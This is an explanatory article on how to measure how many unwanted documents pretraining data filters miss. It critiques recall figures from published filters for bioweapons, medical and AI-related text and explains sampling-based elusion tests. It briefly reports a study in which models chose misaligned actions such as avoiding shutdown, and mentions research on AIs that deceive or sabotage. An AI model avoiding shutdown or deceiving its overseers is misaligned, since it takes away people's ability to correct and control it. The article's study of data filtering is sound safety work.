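# Estimating how many target documents a data filter misses in a web-scale corpus

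## What is a filter's miss rate, and why is it hard to measure on a web corpus?

A filter's miss rate is the share of unwanted documents that it fails to remove. Developers of large language models run automatic filters over the pretraining corpus, the collection of texts from which a model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict what comes next. These filters almost always miss some unwanted documents. In a small collection, anyone can work out the miss rate by reading everything. A web corpus can contain a billion pages, which is too many to read, and perhaps only one page in ten thousand is unwanted, so most of what an auditor reads will be irrelevant.

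Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a web archive run by a non-profit of the same name, holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Developers cut this down heavily. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports starting with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and non-English text left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Academic papers, code and some smaller sources brought the pool to 9.97 billion documents and 9.31 trillion tokens.

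That kind of cleaning removes junk. Developers also filter out particular content for various reasons, one of which is that it contains dangerous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic's models, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology relevant to bioweapons, and their models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material.

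Text about AI is another candidate for filtering. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI. In test scenarios, their model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. Some researchers also want a model trained only on text from before a certain date, so that they can study what was foreseeable at the time. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) built one from Chinese books written before 1840.

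Such a filter usually uses a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for how likely it is to be unwanted. The developer picks a threshold and removes the documents that score above it. These form the flagged set, and the rest form the kept set. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted text but also more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training. With a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier removed 2%. They split long documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A keyword list is a cruder alternative, which might flag any document that contains two listed terms. Here "filter" means the whole procedure, including the threshold, because changing the threshold changes the miss rate.

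### The four counts

Suppose a corpus of 1 billion documents contains 100,000 target documents, meaning those the developer wants to remove. The filter flags 10 million documents, including 98,000 of the targets. Every document falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is a target and whether the filter flags it.

| | Target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98,000 | 9,902,000 | 10,000,000 |
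| Kept | 2,000 | 989,998,000 | 990,000,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 999,900,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The corpus contains N documents, of which T are targets. The filter flags F documents and keeps K. It detects D of the targets and misses M, so T = D + M. All the common measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of the corpus that consists of targets | T / N | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
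| Precision | share of the flagged set that consists of targets | D / F | 0.98%, or about 1 in 102 |
| Recall | share of all targets that the filter flags | D / T | 98% |
| False-negative rate | share of all targets that the filter misses | M / T = 1 − recall | 2% |
| Elusion rate | share of the kept set that consists of missed documents | M / K | 0.0002%, or 1 in 495,000 |
| Residual leakage | missed documents, or the tokens in them | M | 2,000 documents |

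The miss rate usually means the false-negative rate. The example filter does well by that measure, but it is wasteful because it discards about a hundred harmless documents for each target it catches. Developers often accept this waste. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter so that they would miss fewer targets, and Tice and colleagues' keyword list flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data.

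The names of these rates vary between fields, and "false negative rate" has more than one meaning. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) uses it for the share of visible posts that break the rules, which is the elusion rate in the table above. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), which deals with searches of legal and medical documents, calls the same quantity the prevalence in the unretrieved segment. In the example, the false-negative rate is 9,900 times the elusion rate, so a reader who confuses the two will think that a filter which lets through one target in fifty lets through one in half a million.

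### Why accuracy is useless here

Accuracy is the share of all documents that the filter classifies correctly. The example filter is 99.01% accurate, but a filter that flags nothing would be 99.99% accurate, because it would misclassify only the 100,000 targets.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee high recall either. On a billion documents, a filter that is 99.9% accurate makes one million errors. The corpus has only 100,000 targets, so the filter could miss all of them or none, and its recall could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

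Wei and colleagues took up this problem because European law requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. To show that a filter can have high accuracy and still miss most of its targets, they built one from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million reader comments, about 100,000 of them (5.9%) toxic. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones. Toxic comments were almost 600 times as prevalent in that collection as targets are in the example. When targets are rarer, a filter can miss a larger share of them at the same accuracy.

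### Why precision is easy and recall is not

Precision can be checked by reading a sample of the flagged documents. In the example, a thousand of them will contain about ten targets, which is sparse but workable. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their classifier had flagged and found the weapons-related content they were looking for. This was a sensible check, but it gives no information about the documents the classifier kept.

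Recall depends on two counts, the detected targets, D, and the missed ones, M. D is the filter's precision times the size of the flagged set. M is harder to measure because only one document in 495,000 in the kept set is a target. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, gives an average length of 544 words for the web documents in one corpus of 6.4 billion. At 240 words a minute, a person would read for about nine working years per missed document. A labeller who skimmed one document a minute, eight hours a day, would cover some 60,000 documents in six months and would most likely find no targets.

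Webber points out that a small sample with no targets in it suggests perfect recall, so people who grade their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small. Confidence bounds show how high the elusion rate could still be after such a sample. This matters because recall depends on differences between elusion rates that are all close to zero. With 98,000 targets detected, recall is about 50% if one kept document in 10,000 is a target, 91% if it is one in 100,000, and 98% if it is one in 495,000. In all three cases, at least 99.99% of the kept documents are not targets, and a reader who checks a few of them will likely see only ordinary web pages.

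*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for output from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of machine-made nonsense. Two of Common Crawl's monthly crawls contained 36 known pages from one such maze. A search of the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb, a cleaned public corpus, had retained from those crawls found one maze page, which FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with a confidence of 0.985. The page could be found because the site was already known, but an auditor looking for unknown weapons texts does not know which sites to search for.

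Running a strong model over the whole corpus usually takes too much computation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) estimates that running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over one entire corpus would take more than 200,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that run such models. The goal there was to find useful factual pages, the reverse of the problem here, but the computation would be the same. Its developers instead used a cascade that runs lighter filters first, which cut the computation more than tenfold and retained about 95% of the relevant documents. Chen and colleagues also judged that their best-scoring classifier needed too much computation to run over everything. Even a strong model that read every document would miss some of the targets, because it is also a filter.

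### The temptation of a dense test set

The usual way out is to measure the filter on a labelled test set that contains plenty of targets. For precision this goes badly wrong, as Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, show. Let π be the prevalence, R the recall, and f the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

In the running example, R is 98% and f is 0.99%. Those values give a precision of 99% on a test set that is half targets, but only 0.98% on the corpus. Huang and colleagues measured a similar drop in financial data when they ran one detector of market-moving announcements on three sets of candidate dates. Its precision averaged 95.5% on the two sets where real announcements were common, but was 18.3% on the set where they made up about a tenth of the candidates.

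Recall, by definition, does not involve the harmless documents, so a filter that catches 98% of the targets in a dense test set should also catch 98% in a sparse corpus, provided the targets in the corpus are as easy to catch as those in the test set. The prevalence formula does not help if they are not. Huang and colleagues describe recall as a quantity that carries over from pool to pool, but in their own counts it changed with the kind of target. The detector picked up 126 of 140 statements by the US Federal Reserve, or 90%, but only about two-thirds of the inflation and employment releases. Published filters may have the same problem, because their recall figures tend to come from test sets like that of O'Brien and colleagues, where about 36% of the documents were targets.

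### What counts as a target

These calculations depend on someone being able to tell whether a document is a target. For many documents this requires a judgment, and the miss rate depends on that judgment.

Much scientific text is dual-use, useful to both vaccine researchers and poisoners, so labellers can disagree about whether it is a target. Suppose a stricter labeller counts another 100,000 such documents in the example corpus as targets, and the filter had flagged 60,000 of them. With 200,000 targets and 42,000 misses, recall falls from 98% to 79% and residual leakage grows twenty-one-fold, though the filter hasn't changed. A narrow definition has the opposite effect. If "target" means a document with two words from the keyword list, the keyword filter has perfect recall by construction, so the figure is useless for judging the filter.

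How rare the targets are also depends on how they are defined. Tice and colleagues targeted general discussion of AI as well as hostile machines in fiction, such as HAL 9000, and so flagged nearly one document in ten. Chen and colleagues suggest a much smaller category, consisting of research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage, and documents that encourage it to. An auditor could easily find examples of the broad category in a small random sample of web pages, but the narrow one would again require nine years of reading.

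Even a date cutoff can be hard to apply. Liu counts a book as admissible if it was composed before 1840, whenever it was first printed. But many of the available files are twentieth-century critical editions, with modern notes throughout the old text in the same literary style, and a preface from 1890 looks much like one from 1790. An admissible book can therefore contain inadmissible passages. Liu had to filter both books and passages, dropping some books whole and deleting paragraphs from others.

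Target passages inside otherwise harmless documents matter because models learn from them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents. It learned some basic French because a few of those documents contained a stray French sentence. No labeller would have classified those documents as French. An auditor who judges whole documents will overlook such passages and won't count them as misses.

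Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removed as much unwanted medical knowledge and did less damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Token filtering still requires a definition of what counts as medical. Whether the word "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security depends on the sentence around it, and Rathi and Radford describe their own token labels as noisy.

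### Documents or tokens

Residual leakage can be measured in documents or in tokens, and the same number of missed documents can contain very different numbers of tokens. Documents in the K2-V2 web corpus range from 40 to 100,000 words. In the Olmo 3 pool, academic PDFs make up about 1% of the documents but 10% of the tokens, because a PDF averages some 9,600 tokens and a web page about 840. In the example, the filter misses 2,000 documents, which is a false-negative rate of 2% by documents regardless of their length. Those documents would contain 1.7 million tokens if they were typical web pages and 19 million if they were academic papers, where one would expect to find technical knowledge about pathogens.

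Document length also affects the odds of a miss. Under a rule like that of O'Brien and colleagues, where one high-scoring chunk is enough to flag the whole document, a long text gives the classifier more chances to flag it than a short one, so recall may be higher by tokens than by documents. But if only one passage in a missed book is a target, counting all the book's tokens as leakage overstates how much target text got through.

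A model can also train on the same token more than once, because developers repeat sources they think are valuable. The Olmo 3 pool contains 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and this source supplies 152 billion tokens of the final training mix, so the model would train on a missed document from it four or five times on average.

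## What have published filters reported as recall, and what was it measured on?

Most developers publish no results for their filters, including recall. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports to see how language model developers had dealt with harmful text in their training data. They found that developers now tend to release neither their filtering code nor its results. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a filter for harmful text.

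Knowing how much text a filter removes doesn't help much in estimating its recall. Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran several published filters over the same sample of web pages. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences that name Western women, while Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed 0.13%. The word list may remove a lot of harmless text, or the classifier may miss a lot of harmful text, and nobody can tell which without labelling some of the sentences.

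Seven recent papers describe how the developers tested their filter. Four are by O'Brien et al., Chen et al., Tice et al., and Rathi and Radford. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from a web corpus as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a filter that limits a corpus to what children learn up to fifth grade. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a classifier to find harmful documents and adds written reflections to them instead of removing them.

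| Filter | Reported figure | Test documents |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, keyword list | recall 98.02% | biology papers chosen by experts, and rewrites of them |
| The same list | recall 98.21% | the same documents, plus web pages that the list had flagged |
| Chen and colleagues, small classifier | F1 0.94 | answers to exam questions, written by a language model |
| Chen and colleagues, large classifier | F1 0.96 | the same answers |
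| Tice and colleagues, keyword list | recall 100%, as a design goal | 230 documents, mostly from sci-fi keyword hits and AI-safety sites |
| Rathi and Radford, document classifier | F1 0.941 | educational web pages |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document classifier | recall 99%, precision 45% | a random sample of educational web pages |
| *LittleLearner*, full pipeline | recall 97.52% | school texts from an outside collection |
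| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, classifier | precision only | web pages that the classifier had flagged |

Three of these figures are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An F1 score gives only a lower bound on recall. Since precision can't exceed 1, recall must be at least F1 / (2 − F1), so a score of 0.94 is compatible with any recall from 89% to 100%. F1 also depends on how common the targets are in the test set, because precision does.

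### Testing on what the filter has already caught

O'Brien and colleagues report the most precise-looking recall figures in the table, 98.02% and 98.21%. Their filter targets "proxy" biology, meaning knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapons maker would need. It flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The 98.02% was measured on 9,782 target documents: 2,444 papers from an expert-curated collection and 7,338 rewrites, in which a small Llama model (from Meta's family of open models) turned a paper into an article, a lecture or an exam. The 98.21% was measured on the same documents plus 1,027 web pages that a larger Llama model had judged to be targets.

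O'Brien and colleagues took the added web pages from those that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. A recall of 98.02% on 9,782 targets and a recall of 98.21% on 10,809 targets both mean 194 misses, so the list missed none of the 1,027 added pages. The higher recall is therefore not evidence that the list works at least as well on web pages as on papers.

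The second test set contains 6,637 harmless web pages that the first does not. Precision fell from 58.28% on the first set to 44.02% on the second, which implies about 6,635 more false alarms. So the list flagged practically every added page, whether or not it was a target.

O'Brien and colleagues collected these pages mainly to train the optional second stage of their pipeline, a classifier that rechecks flagged documents and restores the harmless ones. Flagged pages are the right training data for this classifier because it only processes flagged pages, but they can't be used to measure the recall of the list that selected them.

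Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Confirming a disease may require a biopsy, which is unpleasant and expensive, so doctors order one mainly for patients whose screening test was positive. Sick patients whom the screening test missed rarely get a biopsy, so most of them aren't counted, and the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) looks higher than it is.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 test positive and 900 test negative. Doctors biopsy all 100 positives and find 60 sick, then biopsy 90 of the negatives and find 3 sick. Going by the biopsies alone, the test caught 60 of 63 sick patients, or 95%. But the doctors checked only a tenth of the negatives. If the same share of the other 810 are sick, there are 30 sick patients among the negatives, and the test caught 60 of 90, or 67%.

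That adjustment is the standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983 in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. For a filter that flags F documents and keeps K, let p be the share of targets among the labelled flagged documents, and e the share of targets among the labelled kept documents. Then

recall = Fp / (Fp + Ke).

Fp estimates the number of detected targets, and Ke estimates the number missed. The correction scales each group up to its true size before comparing them.

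The auditor has to label some kept documents to estimate e. Whether a document is a target must not affect its chance of being labeled, except through things the auditor has recorded and can adjust for, such as whether the filter kept it. If the doctors had picked the 90 test-negative patients who looked most ill, 3 in 90 would be too high a rate for the rest. An auditor makes the same mistake by searching the kept set for suspicious pages and treating them as a representative sample.

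The bioweapons filter fails the first condition for web pages, but we can still work out how few targets the kept documents would have to contain for a given recall. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama label about 75,000 flagged web pages, and it labelled 11.4% of them as targets. The filter's list flagged 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or 34.5 million. If the labelled pages were typical of these, about 3.9 million of the flagged documents were targets. Recall then depends on how many targets are among the 375 million documents the list kept.

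| Share of kept documents that are targets | Missed documents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 5,200 | 72,000 | 98.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38,000 | 99.1% |

The reported 98.21% holds for the web corpus only if no more than about one kept page in 5,200 is a target. The rate may well be that low, but the published test provides no evidence about it. Labelling even a few hundred pages from the kept set would have been enough to test the first row.

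*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also doesn't measure its classifier's recall. The classifier scores 4.7% of documents at 3 or higher and treats these as harmful. A second labelling of 975 documents it had rated severe confirmed that rating for 2.7% and found 61% to be benign, including source code, safety data sheets and domain ownership records. The paper notes that this sample and its other audit sample both came from documents scoring 3 or higher, so they establish low precision but don't measure how many harmful documents score below that threshold.

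The filter's low precision doesn't imply high recall. A classifier that labels source code as severe harm is poor at identifying severe harm, and it could just as easily label severe harm as harmless.

### Testing on documents unlike the corpus

The first of the two bioweapons figures, 98.02%, has no verification bias because the papers were labeled independently of the keyword list. Its weakness is that nearly all the test documents are scientific papers or derived from them.

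This matters more because O'Brien and colleagues built the list from the same expert-curated collection of papers. They used Llama to extract keywords from 15,231 of the papers, looking for scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text, and kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in target papers. The list includes entries such as "dulbecco's modified eagle medium", a nutrient broth for growing cells. A virology paper will contain plenty of such terms, but a forum post that explains a technique in everyday words may contain one or none, and the filter flags only documents with at least two.

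O'Brien and colleagues say that the knowledge could appear in news articles, lecture transcripts or exam questions, and that a classifier trained on papers may perform poorly on these, so they made the rewrites. The rewrites only partly solve this problem, because a model that rewrites a paper as a lecture works from the paper's text and will tend to reuse its vocabulary. They also make the test set look bigger than it is. Its 9,782 targets come from 2,444 papers, in about four versions each, so the 194 misses could come from as few as 49 papers.

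A corpus contains several kinds of target, and its recall is the average over those kinds, weighted by how common each is:

recall = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

where w₁ is the first kind's share of all targets and R₁ is the recall on that kind. Suppose that 60% of the targets on the web read like papers, and the list catches 98% of these, while the other 40% use ordinary language, and the list catches 70%. Overall recall is then 87%. The published test gives a good value for R₁. It gives no value for R₂ or for either of the weights.

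Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write them. For the harmful class, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. For the harmless class, the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The two best classifiers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a description of what to flag, which reached an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which reached 0.94.

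This evaluation is rather easy because every document directly answers a test question, and the questions come from two sources, one about weapons and the other not. Many web pages fit neither type, such as a history of nerve gas or a supplier's catalogue of lab equipment. The higher-scoring classifier also had an advantage because a closely related model wrote the documents it classified.

The next experiment by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence in this literature that such scores can mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the small classifier, then trained models on the filtered data. The small classifier alone reduced the trained models' knowledge of weapons. The two-step filter slightly raised it, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a better F1 score than the small classifier.

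Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones (distribution shift), and that harm may be too subtle to convey in a prompt, so that a model learns it better from examples. Both explanations could be true, since a prompt that captured harm only roughly would work on clear-cut exam answers but fail on the more ambiguous pages of a real corpus. Either way, the ranking of the two classifiers on the test set didn't carry over to the corpus, and there is little reason to expect that their recall did.

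Tice and colleagues used a small set of real documents, which they chose in a way that favours a keyword list. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AIs or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. Most were web pages that contained science-fiction terms, or came from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, or from a dataset of AI-safety writing. The stated goal was a keyword list that would catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the corpus.

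So the list was built to reach 100% recall on the 230 documents. It has 685 terms in nine categories. Of these, 221 are enough to flag a document on their own, such as "Skynet" and "OpenAI". The others work only in pairs, so a word like "robot" has to occur together with one like "evil". With that many terms, a developer can cover any 230 examples by adding words until the list catches them all, so recall on those examples doesn't show how well the list would do on new ones.

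How the test documents were selected also affects the measured recall. A page found by searching for science-fiction terms is likely to contain terms on the filter's list, and an essay from an AI-safety site will usually name an AI company or a risk. The hard cases for this filter are stories in which the machine has an ordinary name and the harm it does is described in words that aren't on the list. Such stories are hard to find by keyword, so they would be missing from the test documents as well as from the flagged set.

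### Testing on a sample of the corpus itself

Drawing test documents from the corpus without using the filter to choose them solves both problems. Two of the medical filters were tested this way, or close to it. Both were applied to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

Rathi and Radford trained their document classifier on 128,000 documents labeled by Claude Sonnet 4, about three-quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.922 on validation documents from the same mixture and 0.941 on a test set of only FineWeb-Edu pages. The score did not drop on web pages alone, which is reassuring about distribution shift, at least for medicine, a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary.

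Glarou and Jaggi randomly sampled 50,000 pages from FineWeb-Edu, labelled each page five times with an open model, Qwen3-30B, and used the majority label. They split the labelled pages into training, development and test sets. Because the sample was random, the test set includes pages that the filter would keep, in their natural proportion. Of the seven papers, only this one clearly describes such a sample.

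Glarou and Jaggi's classifier had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.941 for Rathi and Radford's, though the two teams used nearly the same definition of medical text. Part of the gap could come from the share of medical pages in the test set, which Glarou and Jaggi's figures imply is about 9%. At the threshold with the best F1, their classifier misses 15% of medical pages and has a precision of about 72%. On a test set that was half medical, the same classifier with the same recall would have a precision of 96% and an F1 of 0.90. Differences in F1 between papers may therefore reflect the test sets more than the classifiers.

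At 85% recall, about one in 65 kept pages would be medical, so Glarou and Jaggi chose a much lower threshold. Their filter removes the highest-scoring pages until it has removed 20% of all tokens. On the test set, this catches 99% of the medical pages with 45% precision. About one in 900 kept pages would then be medical.

This 99% is the most trustworthy of the recall figures, but it measures agreement with Qwen's labels, which are imperfect. Qwen had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 pages that the researchers labelled by hand. The recall figure is also based on few misses. If a fifth of the 50,000 pages went into the test set, it would contain about 900 medical pages, and the filter would have missed about nine of them.

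Labelling a random sample works here because medical pages are common. If the targets were one page in 10,000, as pages on many dangerous topics might be, all 50,000 labelled pages would contain about five, too few to distinguish 99% recall from 80%. This is probably why the only clear random sample in this literature comes from a study of a harmless stand-in topic, and why there isn't one for the bioweapons and chemical weapons filters.

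Glarou and Jaggi also used their filter's classifier to sort the held-out web pages on which they measured what the trained model had learned. They note that these evaluation sets may share the filter's blind spots. If the classifier doesn't recognise a type of medical page, those pages stay in the training data and count as general text in the evaluation, so the model's skill at predicting them looks like a success. They therefore added medical papers and exam questions from other sources, which they describe as complementary but not exhaustive.

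A filter that labels whole documents also misses medical passages inside otherwise non-medical ones. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but their token classifier flagged more than a tenth of the tokens in 37% of documents. At least 19% of all documents therefore pass the document filter even though more than a tenth of their tokens are medical.

*LittleLearner* used an independent test that took less work, running the finished filter without adjustment on WeeBit, a separate collection of educational texts graded by age. The filter kept 2.48% of 6,000 passages written for grades 6 to 10, or about 149. Since the developers hadn't used WeeBit to build the filter, this is a fairer test than one on documents from their own collection.

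The paper calls 2.48% a conservative upper bound on leakage, but that claim seems too strong. The WeeBit passages are for grades 2 to 4 or grades 6 to 10, leaving a gap around the filter's boundary. A filter is most likely to let through passages just above fifth-grade level, and the test includes few of them. Also, 2.48% is a false-negative rate, so calculating residual leakage from it requires a count of the advanced passages in the original corpus.

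The developers also searched the kept corpus for advanced phrases such as "kinetic energy", excluding any phrase that shared words with the filter's blocklist. They found at least one of these phrases in 0.09% of passages. This search checks the kept set directly, and excluding the blocklist's words prevents it from merely repeating the filter. But it misses advanced passages that use none of the listed phrases, so the true share could be higher.

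### The developers' reply

The developers of these filters would say that much of this is beside the point, for two reasons.

O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues deliberately filtered far more than they needed to. Rathi and Radford found that even a weak classifier can make a good filter if the threshold is low enough and the model is large enough, although the model gets somewhat worse at everything else. On this view, the margin for error is wide enough that the exact recall doesn't matter.

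Lowering a classifier's threshold does provide a margin of safety for borderline documents. Glarou and Jaggi cut the share of medical pages they missed from 15% to 1% this way. But a lower threshold won't catch a page that scores near zero because it belongs to a type the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. A keyword list has no threshold to lower, so a page with none of the 6,178 terms will pass however cautious the developer is. The second stage of the bioweapons filter examines only pages the list has flagged, so it can lower the pipeline's recall but never raise it.

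The other reason is that a filter is meant to change what the model knows, and developers can test that directly. O'Brien and colleagues report that their unfiltered model answered 52.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, while the model trained with the stricter filter answered 39.9% correctly. Guessing would give 25%. Chen and colleagues' filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%.

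This is a good argument, and the two-step filter is the best example of it. Adding the larger classifier looked like an improvement by F1 score, and only training a model showed that it was a mistake. A developer choosing between two filters should probably rely on results from trained models rather than on classifier scores.

A model's test results are weaker evidence of how much got through the filter, because the tests of the model and the filter often draw on the same source. Chen and colleagues generated their harmful test documents from WMDP questions and then tested their models with WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues used expert-curated papers that include those from which WMDP's biology questions were written. A dangerous topic that WMDP omits would therefore be absent from both tests, and neither would show that a filter had missed every document about it.

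The exam result for the bioweapons filter also applies only to the models tested, which had 6.9 billion parameters and are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Anyone who wants to train a larger model on the same filtered corpus needs to know how many such examples remain in it, and a smaller model's exam score can't be converted into that number.

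## What can a random sample of the kept documents show?

The most direct way to estimate how many targets a filter has missed is to label a random sample of the kept documents. Lawyers do this in large lawsuits, where each side must hand over the documents that match the other side's requests and there are often too many to read. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and reviewers work down the ranking until few relevant ones turn up. They then label a random sample of the documents they never read, to check that they didn't stop too early. This is called an elusion test, a name that *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* credits to the researcher H. L. Roitblat.

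If k of the n sampled documents are targets, the estimated elusion rate is k/n, and a kept set of K documents contains an estimated K × k/n missed targets. This estimate is close to useless when targets are rare. In the running example, 2,000 of the 990 million kept documents are targets, and the true recall is 98%. A sample of 10,000 has a 98% chance of containing no targets, in which case the auditor projects zero missed documents and 100% recall. Otherwise the sample will almost always contain one target, and the auditor projects about 99,000 missed documents and 50% recall. No sample of this size can give an estimate near the 2,000 documents actually missed.

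Legal teams tend to choose a sample size by its margin of error. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) gives 2,395 documents as typical, for a margin of two or three percentage points. That margin is too wide here, because 2% of 990 million documents is almost 20 million, about 200 times the number of targets in the whole corpus.

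### When the sample contains no targets

A sample without targets still limits how many there can be. If a share p of the kept documents are targets, a random document is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the elusion rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty random samples of n kept documents would contain no target documents. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

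If a developer labels 10,000 randomly sampled kept documents and finds no targets, at most 3 in 10,000 kept documents are targets. In the example corpus, the filter could have missed up to 297,000 targets. It caught 98,000, so its recall could be as low as 98,000 / (98,000 + 297,000), or about 25%. Labeling the sample would take four working weeks at a document a minute, and the developer would still know only that recall is between about 25% and 100%.

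A random sample is much more informative when targets are common, as they are for the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues. The reported recall of its keyword list holds on web pages if at most one kept page in 5,200 is a target. Finding no targets in a random sample of about 15,600 kept pages would establish that. This requires labelling far fewer pages than the 75,000 flagged pages labelled to train the second stage.

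For a corpus with prevalence π, the number of clean labels needed to show a recall of at least R is roughly

n ≈ 3 / (π(1 − R)).

By this formula, the number of labels needed grows as the targets get rarer and as the claimed recall gets closer to 100%. It doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so ten billion documents need no more labels than one billion if the targets are equally rare.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws each document separately from the whole kept set. Web corpora are stored in thousands of files, and taking 10,000 pages from only ten of them violates this assumption. If the missed documents come mostly from a few websites, and each site's pages are stored together in one file, the sample is closer to a sample of ten than a sample of 10,000. Finding no targets in ten files is compatible with targets in up to 26% of all the files.

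### When the sample contains a few

The same reasoning works when the sample contains some targets. With k hits in n labels, the upper bound is the elusion rate at which a sample would contain k hits or fewer only 5% of the time. This is the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The lower bound comes from the same calculation in the other direction, using the chance of k hits or more. For 10,000 labels from the example's kept set, the results are:

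| Targets in the sample | Projected misses | Upper bound on misses | Projected recall | Lowest recall at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 297,000 | 100% | 25% |
| 1 | 99,000 | 470,000 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 198,000 | 623,000 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 495,000 | 1.04 million | 17% | 9% |

Finding the first target document in the sample halves the projected recall but reduces the lower limit on recall by only eight percentage points. The lower limit is the more trustworthy figure because it already allows for targets that the sample left out by chance.

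Clopper-Pearson intervals are conservative. The number of hits is always a whole number, so a 95% interval usually can't exclude the true value exactly 5% of the time, and the method keeps that rate at or below 5%. In Webber's example with a sample of 20, the 95% interval contained the true value 97.7% of the time on average.

### Would a good filter pass?

A developer who wants to make a claim about recall needs to know what a clean audit sample would prove and how likely a good filter is to produce one. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test.

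Suppose the developer of the example filter wants to show that its recall is at least 98%. This allows 2,000 missed documents, or one in 495,000 kept documents, so the audit would have to label about 1.5 million of them and find no targets. At a document a minute, that would take one person about twelve years. The filter would probably fail even though the claim is true, because it misses exactly 2,000 documents, and a filter with that many misses has a 5% chance of passing.

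Showing 90% recall is cheaper. The filter may then miss up to 10,889 documents, and about 273,000 clean labels are enough to rule out more. The example filter would pass 58% of the time. In general, if a filter misses M documents and the claim allows L, then

chance of passing ≈ 0.05^(M/L).

To pass a zero-hit test 95% of the time, a filter can miss at most about 1/58 as many documents as the claim allows. For the 90% claim, the limit is about 187 misses, which requires a recall of at least 99.8%. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a filter is bad.

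The developer can make the test fairer by allowing a few hits and labelling more documents to compensate. A filter with 90% recall has a 5% chance of passing each test in this table.

| Hits allowed | Labels needed | Chance that the example filter (98% recall) passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272,000 | 58% |
| 1 | 431,000 | 78% |
| 2 | 572,000 | 89% |
| 3 | 705,000 | 94% |

Raising the chance of passing from 58% to 94% takes about two and a half times as many labels. The developer has to choose the row before labelling starts. A developer who plans for no hits, finds one, and then continues to 431,000 labels has had two chances to pass, so the 5% no longer holds.

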